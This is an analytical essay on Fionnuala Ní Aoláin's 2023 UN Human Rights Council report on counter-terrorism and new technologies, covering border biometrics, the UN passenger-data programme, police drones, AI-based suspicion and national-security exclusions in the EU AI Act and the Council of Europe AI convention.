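# Fionnuala Ní Aoláin's 2023 UN report on counter-terrorism and new technologies

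## The report and its standing

*Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies* (2023) is a report to the United Nations Human Rights Council by Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, who was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism. It examines what happens when governments acquire biometrics, drones, artificial intelligence and spyware in the name of fighting terrorism. Ní Aoláin claims that states present these technologies as exceptional measures against an exceptional threat and promise to limit their use, but seldom keep to those limits.

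Ní Aoláin puts much of the blame on a gap in international law. States have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, so each government can write one that suits it, and its powers against "terrorists" are only as narrow as that definition. The gap remains, and *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026) reports that her successor, Ben Saul, was recommending an internationally recognised definition in January 2026.

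### The office and its holder

A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, appoints to report on one subject or country. *Special Procedures*, from Northeastern's Center for Global Law and Justice, explains that these experts serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments, and normally for no more than six years. They have no power to give orders. According to the Samoa Ombudsman (2022), they visit countries that invite them, write to governments about alleged violations, produce annual thematic studies and help to develop human rights standards.

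The Council's predecessor, the Commission on Human Rights, created the counter-terrorism post in April 2005 by resolution 2005/80 (Al-Thani, 2023, *The 52nd Session of the Human Rights Council*). Its holder advises states on countering terrorism without violating rights and collects information on states' violations. Several other UN bodies work on terrorism, but the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2025) describes this post as the only one with a mandate to report on counter-terrorism exclusively from a human rights perspective. In April 2025, the Council renewed the mandate for three more years (UN Geneva, 2025).

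Ní Aoláin was the third person to hold the post. ILGA's *Special Rapporteur on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights* (2024), a factsheet from a federation of LGBTI groups, dates her start to August 2017, after Martin Scheinin of Finland and Ben Emmerson of the United Kingdom. She served for just over six years, until Saul, a professor of international law in Sydney, took over on 1 November 2023, according to Justice With Children (2025).

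Ní Aoláin is an Irish legal scholar who has long studied the law of emergencies, and an executive editor of the online law forum Just Security. The report cites some of her earlier work, including a 2020 study of biometric data written with Krisztina Huszti-Orbán and her own 2022 article on emergency powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Her first report to the UN General Assembly, in 2017, had already named permanent states of emergency, and the absorption of exceptional security powers into ordinary law, as a priority. The 2023 report applies the same thesis to technology. Because she knew the pattern well before she looked for it here, readers have reason both to take her seriously and to check whether the cases she chose could have supported a different conclusion.

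### How a report that binds nobody can matter

Ní Aoláin's recommendations are not legally binding in themselves. But some restate obligations in treaties that most states have already accepted, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the rights to life and privacy. A state that disregards those recommendations may therefore still be breaking the law. Her own additions (a new oversight body and a halt to some sales) are only advice.

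Advice can still end up in statutes, most directly when the expert comments on a bill. Ní Aoláin lists 21 states and the European Union as having received her reviews of legislation since 2021. It also helps to give advice while a text is being drafted, as she did in two recommendations on European AI texts that were still under negotiation. Her annex offers wording for rules on spyware that a government could copy directly into a treaty.

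The slower way is through soft law, texts that are not legally binding but that states and courts come to treat as a standard. In a chapter on how UN experts contribute to international law, Dominguez Redondo points out that the resolutions creating their posts are political and open-ended, which leaves experts free to draw on a wide range of legal texts and to propose concepts that no treaty yet contains.

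Ní Aoláin is wary of others using this same process. Her 2019 report to the UN General Assembly covered counter-terrorism bodies whose soft law later becomes binding, and she wanted human rights experts involved in producing it. In 2023 she raised the issue again over the Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text on terrorists' use of new technologies from the Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee. She praised the committee's open drafting process. But the text does not address states' own abuse of armed drones and surveillance, and she warned that building narrow guidance on it, even as soft law, could undercut binding rules under negotiation elsewhere. A non-binding text from a security committee can be as influential as one from a human rights expert, and probably has more money behind it.

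People who work with the mandate see its reach as limited. In *Statement on the 20th Anniversary of the Mandate of the Special Rapporteur*, Praxl-Tabuchi (2025) credited it with bringing badly needed attention to abuses, but called it "sorely insufficient" compared with the scale of harm that states do in the name of countering terrorism.

### What the document contains

The report, UN document A/HRC/52/39, is dated 1 March 2023, and Ní Aoláin presented it to the Council on 14 March. It runs to 22 pages and 59 numbered paragraphs, with an annex. She describes her year's activities, sets out three trends she sees across the field, and then discusses the technologies one at a time, with nine paragraphs on biometrics, eleven on drones, ten on surveillance and three on artificial intelligence. Another part concerns victims of terrorism, above all the children in detention camps in north-eastern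 Syria. She wants states to treat these children primarily as victims and to bring them home.

Ní Aoláin asks states to adopt data protection laws, properly fund oversight of intelligence agencies, provide remedies for people whose data officials have misused, and end cooperation that gives high-risk technology to governments with poor human rights records. She asks UN bodies to assess the risks of the technical help they give, and wants an audit of the UN programme that helps states collect data on air travellers. She also wants stricter regulation of companies, with serious fines for those that do not check what their products will do.

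Ní Aoláin's demands vary in strength between the report's summary, its recommendations and her remarks to the press. In the summary, she calls for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons and a moratorium (a temporary halt) on transfers of surveillance technology. Neither is among the numbered recommendations at the end, where she asks for robust controls on surveillance exports. The recommendations do include narrower moratoriums, one on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as face recognition by street cameras, and another on cooperation that passes high-risk technology to abusive states. She went further when speaking to the press, calling for a pause in the use of intrusive high-risk technologies generally until safeguards exist, as UN News reported in *Counter-terrorism 'rhetoric' used to justify rise of surveillance technology*.

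Ní Aoláin did no new empirical study for the report. Most of its 84 footnotes cite other UN documents: reports by earlier rapporteurs and by the High Commissioner for Human Rights, resolutions, and letters from UN experts to governments, including those of China and Israel. The rest cite academic articles, research by campaign groups, press stories and company web pages. For example, she cites a 2014 BBC story for a drone that fires pepper spray and a manufacturer's catalogue entry for one that drops tear gas.

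This is normal for the genre, and it works well enough for showing that a practice exists, but less well for showing how common it is. Ní Aoláin writes that limits on exceptional technologies "rarely hold", but she has not counted the cases in which a limit did hold. Her *Global Study on the Impact of Counter-Terrorism on Civil Society*, from the same period, gathered evidence differently. ICNL's summary of it mentions 13 regional consultations, 108 written submissions and two surveys.

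### The legal ideas she relies on

Human rights law allows governments to restrict many rights, provided that each restriction is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. Police who ask an airline for one suspect's booking data can probably explain why they need it. A government that collects the passenger name record (itinerary, contacts, payment details) of everyone who flies, and keeps it long after the flight, must justify doing so to millions of people it doesn't suspect of anything. Ní Aoláin thinks this kind of blanket collection is hard to reconcile with the requirements of necessity and proportionality.

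In a public emergency, a state may go further and temporarily suspend some rights, which lawyers call derogation. Non-derogable rights cannot be suspended even then. The right to life is the standard example. A government facing an insurgency may impose a curfew but may not kill suspects arbitrarily, and Ní Aoláin applies this rule to drone strikes on alleged terrorists abroad. But most of the harms in her report concern other rights. States can restrict and even suspend the rights to privacy, expression and assembly, so the argument over them is nearly always about whether a measure was necessary and proportionate. This may be why she calls privacy a "gateway" right. A person under surveillance first loses some privacy, and may then lose the confidence to protest, speak to a journalist or instruct a lawyer.

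The report's standard for companies is human rights due diligence, a duty under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. A firm should check before a sale, and keep checking afterwards, whether its product will harm people's rights, and should act on what it finds. For example, a supplier of face recognition software would find out how a foreign police force plans to use it, and would cancel the contract if officers began to track opposition rallies. The Guiding Principles are not binding, and Ní Aoláin concedes in her annex that the lack of an enforcement arm undermines them.

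The Security Council's fifteen members, by contrast, can impose legal duties on every state in the UN when they act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace. They used this power in resolution 2396 of 2017, which requires states to develop systems that collect biometric data to identify terrorists. Ní Aoláin objects that the Council wrote this duty with little outside consultation and hardly any detail on human rights. States must still meet their existing treaty obligations on privacy when they collect the data. But the duty to collect it came with software and a UN assistance programme focused on deadlines, while the detailed safeguards she proposes are supported only by her recommendation.

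### The debate in the Council

About fifty delegations spoke when Ní Aoláin presented the report. The fullest account is UN Geneva's *Counter-terrorism and Security Are Frequently Used To Cover for the Adoption of...*, a press summary that lists the speakers but mostly leaves out who said what. Many speakers agreed with her that the technologies were both promising and dangerous, and some backed her calls for moratoriums and for a ban on autonomous weapons.

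A few governments published their own statements. In the *Statement of Ireland* (2023), from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, the Irish delegation shared Ní Aoláin's concern that states were using these technologies against legitimate dissent, and supported strong oversight and due diligence by companies. In the UK government's *UN HRC52* (2023), the British delegation welcomed her recommendations and added that biometric information helps to combat terrorism and must be used lawfully. Neither delegation mentioned any moratorium or the security exclusions in AI law, parts of the report that would restrict governments and are harder for them to take up than the report as a whole is to welcome.

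Some other speakers accused Ní Aoláin of being selective, ignoring basic facts about certain countries and relying on false information. According to Al-Thani, she answered that she criticised all parties equally.

The more substantial disagreement was about whether the technologies work. Some speakers said that drones and the sharing of biometric data had already improved intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and that the international community must not come second in a technological race against terrorists. Ní Aoláin replied that counter-terrorism which breaks human rights law is bad counter-terrorism, because it creates the conditions for more violence. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on Torture* (2023) records that at the end of the debate she said she had grown up in a society that had experienced conflict and terrorism, and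 knew the harm they caused.

Her reply does not fully answer the objection. Both sides could be right, because a drone or a database might stop a particular attack and still, over the years, add to the grievances that lead to others. Settling the question would require knowing how many attacks the technologies had prevented and how much violence their abuse had provoked. The UN's summary of the debate contains no figures on either. In the report, Ní Aoláin asserts that badly designed responses have often made violence worse, but she cites no study for this.

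## How exceptional security measures become ordinary: biometrics and drones

Ní Aoláin sees three trends in how governments use new technologies against terrorism. They cite terrorism to justify adopting high-risk tools, and write national security exemptions into the laws that would otherwise regulate them. They mention human rights without examining how the tools affect them, so serious regulation never follows. Finally, tools that officials first used in narrow security settings spread into everyday life, a shift she calls "predictable and insidious".

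She doesn't set out her argument in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. States have no agreed definition of terrorism, so each government decides who counts as a terrorist.
2. A government can win acceptance for an intrusive technology by pointing to an exceptional threat and promising to use the technology narrowly.
3. Oversight is weak, so nobody holds the government to its promise.
4. Officials therefore use the technology on more people and for more purposes, until it is an ordinary part of policing or administration.

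The conclusion also assumes that officials will want to do more with a tool once they have it. Ní Aoláin takes this for granted. The assumption is probably safe, since officials have already paid for the equipment and trained people to use it.

Governments stretch the word "terrorist". Under China's Counter-Terrorism Law, officials in Xinjiang reportedly collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents on a mass scale. In a newer example, Ní Aoláin's successor, Ben Saul, told Baroni (2026), in *UN Special Rapporteur Ben Saul*, that governments in the Americas now list drug cartels as terrorist organisations and that the United States has fired missiles at boats whose occupants may have included fishermen. Saul proposed a model definition of terrorism in March 2026, but he expects no early breakthrough in treaty talks that have lasted more than 25 years.

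### Biometric data at the border

Ní Aoláin's main example is Security Council resolution 2396, which in 2017 required states to collect biometric data, including fingerprints, photographs and facial recognition data. The Council was worried about foreign fighters, people who had travelled to join groups such as Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

Ní Aoláin accepts that the worry about fighters crossing borders was reasonable but objects to the scale of the response. She argues that the Security Council responded to a specific regional threat by requiring states to collect biometric data from everyone who crosses a border anywhere. The wording she quotes is narrower, referring only to identifying terrorists, but a machine can't find one wanted face in a queue without scanning everyone in it, so her reading is fair in practice. She adds that nobody has accurate global figures on how many fighters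 crossed borders, and that governments now use border biometrics to control migration.

But her account of the threat needs correcting. She writes that intelligence services had seen the movement of "(potentially) hundreds of fighters". In June 2015 Hassan Baage, an official on the Security Council's counter-terrorism staff, said that more than 25,000 people from more than 100 states had gone abroad to join terrorist groups, according to Biometric Update's *UN calls for expanded use of advance passenger information*. Ní Aoláin may have meant only the smaller number of fighters leaving Iraq and Syria, but as a figure for the whole problem, "hundreds" is too low by a factor of at least 25.

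This weakens her claim that the threat was regional. If recruits came from more than 100 countries, border checks in a handful of them would have missed many. It weakens her point about proportionality much less. Airlines carried 2.3 billion passengers in 2021, when the pandemic was still reducing travel, so even 25,000 fighters would be about one for every 92,000 passengers. The comparison is crude, but a government would still have to explain why it needs everyone else's data and why a more targeted check wouldn't catch most of the same people.

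Biometric data are also hard to secure again once they reach the wrong hands, because a person can't replace an iris like a stolen password. Ní Aoláin notes that when coalition forces left Afghanistan in August 2021, the Taliban obtained biometric devices that American forces had left behind, along with extensive personal data. She mentions this in a footnote, without citing a source or saying what the Taliban did with the data. The episode also differs from the failure in her main argument, because no official decided to expand the use of the data.

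### The UN's passenger data programme

Resolution 2396 also required states to build the capacity to use passenger name records. Since 2019, the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and its partner agencies have helped them do this through the Countering Terrorist Travel Programme. They help governments draft laws, set up a national unit to analyse passenger data and install goTravel, software that the Netherlands developed and donated. Ní Aoláin discusses the programme under biometrics, but it handles booking records and basic passport and flight details, which are not biometric.

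Airlines send the data to the national unit, which checks names against watchlists. The unit can also screen all passengers using "risk indicators" it chooses, to flag people not yet under suspicion. In the October 2023 *Position Paper of the Special Rapporteur on the Promotion and Protection*, Ní Aoláin stresses that the UN doesn't control these indicators and that states need not disclose them.

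In the March report she raises four concerns about the system. Booking data reveal a great deal about a person's life, including where they went, who went with them and who paid. The system collects these data from every traveller. States keep the data long enough to build a record of someone's behaviour, although checking a traveller against a watchlist would take only moments. They also share the data with other states whose protections may be much weaker. The October paper gives the software's default storage period as five years. Officials mask names and contact details after six months but can unmask them later.

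According to the paper, the countries in line for the software included Sudan, whose government was under a UN arms embargo, and Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Vietnam, whose records on torture, detention or free expression had concerned UN human rights bodies. Recipient governments sign undertakings, but the UN can't enforce them. It has no access to the passenger data and no obvious way to withdraw its support from a government that misuses the data.

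The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *goTravel* defends the programme by saying that it has emphasised compliance with international obligations since its launch. A better defence is that the UN would itself be running a vast surveillance system if its staff could see every traveller's bookings in order to police abuse. Ní Aoláin partly concedes this in a footnote, where she accepts that UN agencies are probably not suited to permanent monitoring. But without such monitoring, the decision about who receives the software matters more, because it may be the last one the UN can control.

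Passenger data also provide her best evidence that the purposes of security measures widen. In 2014 the Security Council called on states to collect basic passenger details to detect travel by people on its sanctions list. In 2017 it added booking records and extended the aim to terrorist offences in general. In 2019 it added organised crime, including purely domestic cases. The programme has since expanded beyond aviation. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Countering Terrorist Travel Programme*, a page from about 2025, describes national units that also analyse data from sea and land travel.

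This sequence fits her conclusion better than it fits her explanation. The Council widened the purpose itself, in public resolutions, and no official secretly broke a promise. An agreed definition of terrorism would not have prevented this, since the system collects data from everyone and the last extension concerned a different kind of crime. The process lacked an outside body that could ask the Council whether each extension was necessary.

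### The missing audit

In March 2023 Ní Aoláin asked the UN Secretary-General to begin an internal inspection or an independent external audit of the programme. In *Mid-Term Independent Joint Evaluation United Nations Countering Terrorist Travel Programme*, published the same month, Allan, Khan and Cullis (2023) called the programme successful by many measures. The three evaluators were external, but two of the UN bodies running the programme had hired them and managed their work. Ní Aoláin objected that a proper review would have been fully independent and involved the UN's human rights and refugee agencies.

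She also complained that the evaluation had endorsed the programme without reservation. This is unfair to Allan and colleagues, who found that the programme had not properly defined or measured its impact and wanted its human rights training to cover more than data protection. They also noted that no national unit set up through the programme was fully functioning yet, so they must have had little real use of passenger data to examine. The programme's managers accepted the recommendation on training and said they were looking at ways to monitor compliance after installing goTravel.

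The audit she asked for does not seem to have taken place. The nearest equivalent is the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services' *Evaluation of the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism* (2025), which covers the whole office from 2020 to 2024. The inspectors found that the office focused too much on delivering its own assistance and too little on coordinating the work of other UN bodies. This finding concerns management and does not establish whether any government has misused passenger data.

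The UN also did not pause the programme, although Ní Aoláin urged it to in October 2023. Her paper came out without publicity on the second-to-last day of her term. More than a year later, the campaigners at Papers, Please! (2025) complained that the UN had heeded little of it. Privacy International's *Travellers' surveillance* introduces a briefing with further recommendations, which the group shared in draft with the UN office.

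Growth has been steady since then. In October 2023 only Norway and Botswana had goTravel fully in place, and another 65 states were in negotiation. By about 2025 the programme was working with 91 states and giving 69 of them its full package of help, though not all 69 were necessarily running the software. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *New Articles* lists more recent activity, including a workshop in Indonesia and advanced goTravel training in the Philippines.

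Safeguards have developed more slowly. The UN has had a general policy since 2013 on checking the human rights records of security forces it supports. Its counter-terrorism office adopted its own procedure for applying that policy only in September 2025, according to Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Incremental Reform*. They found little evidence that the office makes its help conditional on governments complying with human rights, or suspends work when it can't reduce the risks.

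### Drones, from targeted killing to policing

Ní Aoláin's discussion of drones starts with the killing of alleged terrorists abroad. Her predecessor, Ben Emmerson, reviewed dozens of strikes between 2001 and 2013, from Afghanistan to the Occupied Palestinian Territory, and criticised the lack of transparency around them. Ní Aoláin goes further and disputes the legality of using lethal drones outside a state's own territory.

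Ní Aoláin starts from the legal ban on arbitrary killing. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, accepts that killing that follows the laws of war is generally not arbitrary. Whether a killing is lawful therefore depends largely on whether the target was really part of an armed conflict. A government that stretches the idea of war to cover a suspect in a distant country loses that justification, and in her view the killing then violates the right to life.

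Drones have since become ordinary police equipment. Ní Aoláin reported in early 2023 that more than 1,000 police departments in the United States used them, as did at least 40 forces in the United Kingdom, according to a 2020 study. She also cited another UN expert's finding that at least 20 non-state groups, including the Houthis, Islamic State and a Mexican cartel, had reportedly obtained drones. These totals are very likely higher now.

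Early police drones were flying cameras, while later ones commonly have thermal imaging, automatic tracking and loudspeakers. Manufacturers also offer police a French model that carries up to 18 tear gas grenades and a South African one that fires pellets, paintballs or pepper spray. Ní Aoláin names no police force that has bought either, so the examples are better evidence of what companies hope to sell than of what police use. She also expects operators to move towards very small drones. Around 20 armed forces already used the Black Hornet, which weighs less than 20 grams and is almost silent.

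Ní Aoláin wants police who use drones to accept the duties that already apply to dangerous operations, but she doesn't ask for a ban. She takes the first of these duties from *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom*, a 1995 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. British soldiers had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar. The judges examined both the decision to fire and how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation, and they found a violation in the planning. Ní Aoláin concludes that police must plan each potentially harmful drone operation in advance. They may not launch a drone routinely or because an officer prefers it, and any use that risks death or serious injury must be strictly necessary given the threat.

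The state must also investigate any death that may have been unlawful. She relies on the Minnesota Protocol, the UN's guidance on investigating such deaths, which calls for a prompt, thorough, independent and transparent inquiry. If a gas canister dropped from a drone killed a demonstrator, investigators from outside the force would need to establish who ordered the flight, what the operator could see and whether officers had considered a safer method. The victim's family would have to be able to scrutinise the inquiry.

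These duties fit armed drones well, but most of the police drones she describes carry only cameras. Filming a protest does not in itself put anyone's life at risk, so protesters would get little help from *McCann* and would have to rely on their rights to privacy and freedom of assembly, which governments can restrict more easily.

Ní Aoláin repeats the UN Secretary-General's call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. She gives the subject one sentence in her discussion of drones and makes no separate case for the ban. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva decided to start developing international rules, but left open whether these will be legally binding.

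### Does the pattern hold?

The use of biometrics, drones and spyware spread beyond its original limits, and Ní Aoláin examines no technology that stayed within them. Readers can therefore learn a lot from her cases about why exceptional measures spread, but not how often they do.

Ní Aoláin's best reply would be that she can justify oversight without knowing how often limits on these technologies fail. Engineers inspect bridges without first proving that most collapse, because they know how a collapse happens and what damage it does. If governments can widen the use of a technology with no outside check, and can't easily undo the harm, that is reason enough to require oversight before they adopt it. This argument is more modest than her claim that limits "rarely hold", but it would support most of her recommendations.

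Her October paper includes a partial counterexample, in which a court did impose limits. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a Belgian challenge to the collection of passenger data under EU law. The judges confined the use of booking records to terrorism and serious crime. They also required fixed, non-discriminatory criteria for flagging passengers, and judicial review before officials use the records after a journey. Six months later, however, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, thought that many member states, perhaps most, were still not complying.

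The ruling nevertheless supports her view of oversight. Campaigners could challenge the European system because there was a law to contest and a court with the power to restrict it. A traveller flagged by a national unit using goTravel may have no comparable court at home, and the UN can't enforce the promises the government made when it received the software.

Police use of drones is harder for Ní Aoláin to attribute to counter-terrorism, because it has a simpler explanation. Small drones became cheap, and in 2016 American aviation regulators opened civilian airspace to them. She notes herself that police use expanded rapidly after that. Police would probably have bought drones for searches and traffic accidents even if no government had ever used one against a terrorist. She says several countries justified police drones by citing terrorism, but she doesn't name the countries or show that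 the argument changed anyone's decision.

Ní Aoláin could answer that a low price explains why police can afford drones, but not why they may fly them over a demonstration or keep the footage. Those are legal decisions, and an appeal to security may well make legislators less inclined to set limits. To show that it did, she would need to compare places where police cited terrorism with places where they bought the same drones for ordinary reasons, and check whether the rules were weaker where police cited terrorism.

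## AI as grounds for suspicion, and the exclusion of security from AI law

Artificial intelligence lets officials draw conclusions from the data that border systems and police cameras collect about people. Ní Aoláin describes AI in counter-terrorism as a forecasting tool. Its inputs include criminal justice records, travel and communications data, social media and health data. Officials use it to profile people, to mark places where they expect crime or attacks, and to flag individuals as suspects or future reoffenders.

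When an AI system flags someone, police may search, question or arrest them, and an intelligence service may begin closer surveillance. Ní Aoláin argues that an AI assessment alone should not be the basis for reasonable suspicion, the legal threshold for many of these steps, because AI is "inherently probabilistic".

She discusses AI only briefly and names no system that any government has used. All three footnotes to the discussion cite the same earlier report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. She offers no cases to test her claim against, so readers have to judge it on its logic.

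### Why uncertainty is the wrong objection

All evidence is probabilistic, so police could never arrest anyone if uncertainty alone disqualified it. Witnesses can pick out the wrong person, informants can lie, and laboratories report a DNA match along with the odds that a stranger would match by chance. Reasonable suspicion is itself a judgment of likelihood and falls well short of proof.

A better objection comes from *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1990. Police in Northern Ireland had arrested three people on suspicion of terrorism, two of whom had IRA-related convictions from about seven years earlier. The judges required facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence, and held that old convictions could not be the sole basis for suspicion.

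The judges objected that the government had failed to show what these people might have done since their convictions. They were not rejecting the evidence for being uncertain, since a past conviction probably does raise the odds that someone will offend again. An AI profile built from travel habits and contacts often has the same weakness, because it can show that someone resembles past offenders without identifying anything the person has done.

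### One flag in a thousand

Another objection is that terrorists are very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people fly in a year, that 100 of them are real suspects, and that a system detects 99% of these suspects and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent travellers.

- Suspects flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Innocent travellers flagged: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000
- Chance that a flagged traveller is a suspect: 99 ÷ 100,099 ≈ 0.001

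Only about one in a thousand flagged travellers is a suspect. An official who hears that the system detects 99% of suspects may wrongly assume that a flagged traveller has a 99% chance of being one.

The flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a traveller is a suspect from one in a million to about one in a thousand. That might justify a second look at a booking but not an arrest, since police who arrested everyone the system flagged would be wrong about 999 times in 1,000.

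The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the flags to be right. Better software might achieve this, but it would be hard to tell whether it had. A hundred suspects are very few cases to train or test a system on, and officials can't count the suspects they missed.

Now suppose that detectives run the same system on 1,000 people whom they already have reasons to investigate, and that 100 are real suspects. It flags 99 suspects and about one innocent person. Nearly every flag is now right because the detectives already had facts about these people. In practice the system would probably flag more innocent people, since those who attract an investigation tend to look more like suspects. So Ní Aoláin is right that an AI assessment *alone* should not be grounds for suspicion, at least when officials screen the general public.

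### What the EU's judges did about false matches

In its June 2022 ruling on the Belgian challenge, Case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) noted that when officials reviewed the people whom automated checks had identified in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six proved to be false matches.

The figures of one in six and one in a thousand aren't comparable. The European checks looked for serious crime as well as terrorism, and they included comparisons with watchlists, where the software only has to recognise someone the authorities are already seeking. A match that survived review also wasn't proof of guilt.

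The judges let the system stand. They accepted that it had already helped to identify dangerous passengers, but held that its suitability depended essentially on human review of the matches. An official must examine each match individually before passing it on, and no authority may base a decision that significantly affects a passenger solely on the automated result. The criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime, and must take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances. Even neutrally worded criteria may not put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion.

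The judges held that the requirement of fixed criteria also rules out self-learning AI systems that can change their criteria, or the weight they give to each, without human intervention or review. They worried that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, the reviewer has little to check and the passenger may have no effective way to challenge the match in court.

The ban may not cover software that has learned from past data but that engineers then freeze and review before use, because its criteria no longer change by themselves. The objection about opacity would still apply if the reviewers couldn't explain a match.

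Human review can also fail. A tired official with hundreds of unexplained flags to clear may simply trust the software. The European figures are mildly reassuring, since reviewers rejected most of the software's flags.

Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019) argues that well-regulated predictive AI could help states protect the right to life while improving transparency. This is plausible, because human suspicion is often opaque too. A border guard's hunch may leave no record, whereas an auditor can run a program on thousands of old cases to see whether it flags one ethnic group more often. But the law must give somebody outside the agency the right to run that test.

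### The clauses that leave security out

When Ní Aoláin wrote her report, the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation of 46 states, was drafting a treaty on AI. She asked the EU to remove the national security exclusions from the draft Act. She wanted the treaty to cover AI for national defence, and warned that it would otherwise be irrelevant to the region's greatest human rights concerns.

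Ní Aoláin's request to the EU is not quite consistent. She recommends removing the security exclusions, but in her discussion of AI she asks only that they be proportionate and consistent with existing EU law, a position that is easier to defend.

The EU kept an exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which exempts AI systems that organisations of any type market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under the same article, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

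The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. According to its preamble, the Act covers systems intended for both intelligence and police work, as well as military systems that police later use. This meets much of Ní Aoláin's separate demand that the Act cover dual-use systems. The Act also covers police who investigate terrorism, as law enforcement, and Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, which she had feared it would exclude.

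The EU AI Act contains a version of Ní Aoláin's rule on suspicion. Article 5 bans AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. But the ban does not apply to an intelligence service that uses the same software exclusively for national security.

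The Council of Europe rejected her request on defence outright. Article 3 of its convention reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Governments may also choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions.

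The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it binds only the parties that ratify it.

### Is the exclusion justified?

Supporters of the EU's exclusion can cite the EU's founding treaty, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". On this view, the EU had no power to regulate intelligence services, even if the rules would have been sensible.

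The Court of Justice has read the treaty more narrowly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about telecommunications data, it held that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by citing national security. In the passenger data case, it held that the EU's general data protection law covered the airlines' collection of data, even though the data were for the police, because airlines are not public authorities. Article 2(3) makes a similar distinction difficult for AI, because it exempts a private contractor that runs a system purely for national security along with the agency that hired it.

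The treaty argument also does not apply to the Council of Europe. Its members negotiated the AI convention as sovereign states and could have included defence and security.

Secrecy is a more practical concern, because an intelligence service that published how its software picks out suspects would help them avoid detection. That is a reason to use security-cleared inspectors and confidential registers, but it doesn't justify having no AI-specific inspection at all. The AI Act already provides for a non-public register of many police systems.

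Supporters of the exclusion can also point to other laws that still apply. The European Convention on Human Rights binds intelligence services, and countries have their own surveillance statutes. But a general right to privacy doesn't specify how often an agency must test a model for errors or what records it must keep. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Rule of Law and Human Rights Aspects of Using AI for Counter-Terrorism* finds that it is still unclear how human rights law governs these uses. People who never learn that a system flagged them are also unlikely to sue.

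Other laws may also have gaps. Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*, by staff of the campaign groups Privacy International and Statewatch, cites a study of data protection in 14 African countries, which found that national security exemptions limited the scope of the law in seven.

The exclusion is easier to justify for a missile's guidance system than for software that profiles a country's own residents. The AI Act regulates AI largely as a product, and the laws of war suit weapons better. A domestic intelligence system does much the same work as a police system, but its mistakes are less likely to be discovered.

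### Face recognition in public places

Ní Aoláin wanted a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces at least until the authorities could show that the technology met privacy standards and had no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination.

The AI Act's ban is much narrower, covering only real-time identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. Police may still search recorded footage under separate rules. They may also use live recognition to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to find suspects in listed serious crimes, and to prevent imminent threats to life or a "genuine and foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack".

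A country can use these exceptions only after passing a law that permits live recognition. Police then need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, although in an emergency they may start first and apply within 24 hours. Ní Aoláin criticises security exceptions because nobody holds governments to their promises, but here the judge or authority can at least refuse authorisation.

The word "foreseeable" is the weak point, because a government that keeps its terrorism alert high for years could argue that an attack is always foreseeable. The judges in the passenger data case faced this problem when they allowed states under a "genuine and present or foreseeable" terrorist threat to monitor all flights within the EU. They required a time limit, which a state may extend if the threat persists, and effective review by a court or independent body.

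Two of Ní Aoláin's conditions for lifting her proposed moratorium concern errors and bias, which better software could reduce. But a camera network that never made a mistake could follow everyone, and would threaten privacy more than an unreliable one. As the technology improves, her case for a moratorium will depend increasingly on the privacy condition.

### What her successor added

Ben Saul launched a position paper on AI and counter-terrorism in New York in October 2025. The UN Human Rights Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), a note for a later discussion of the paper, covers more uses of AI than Ní Aoláin did, including military targeting. According to the note, many systems are still in development and unproven in real conditions, and companies that profit from the AI boom may overstate the benefits. A government can't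 show that an intrusion is proportionate by citing a benefit it hasn't demonstrated.

The note calls for rejecting "troubling exemptions" for national, public and border security, military and law enforcement purposes. Saul is more moderate. In a passage that Just Security quotes, he sees promise in the EU's approach as long as lawmakers avoid "excessive exceptions". He apparently accepts some exceptions as legitimate, which is close to Ní Aoláin's milder request.

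Saul also expects AI to bring abuses like those of earlier counter-terrorism technologies. Starling Lab (2026), a research group that contributed to the paper, highlights his warning that mass surveillance with AI can lead to the suppression of activists, minorities and journalists. This forecast, based on what governments did with older tools, is reasonable because AI means surveillance is no longer limited by the number of people an agency can employ to read what it collects.

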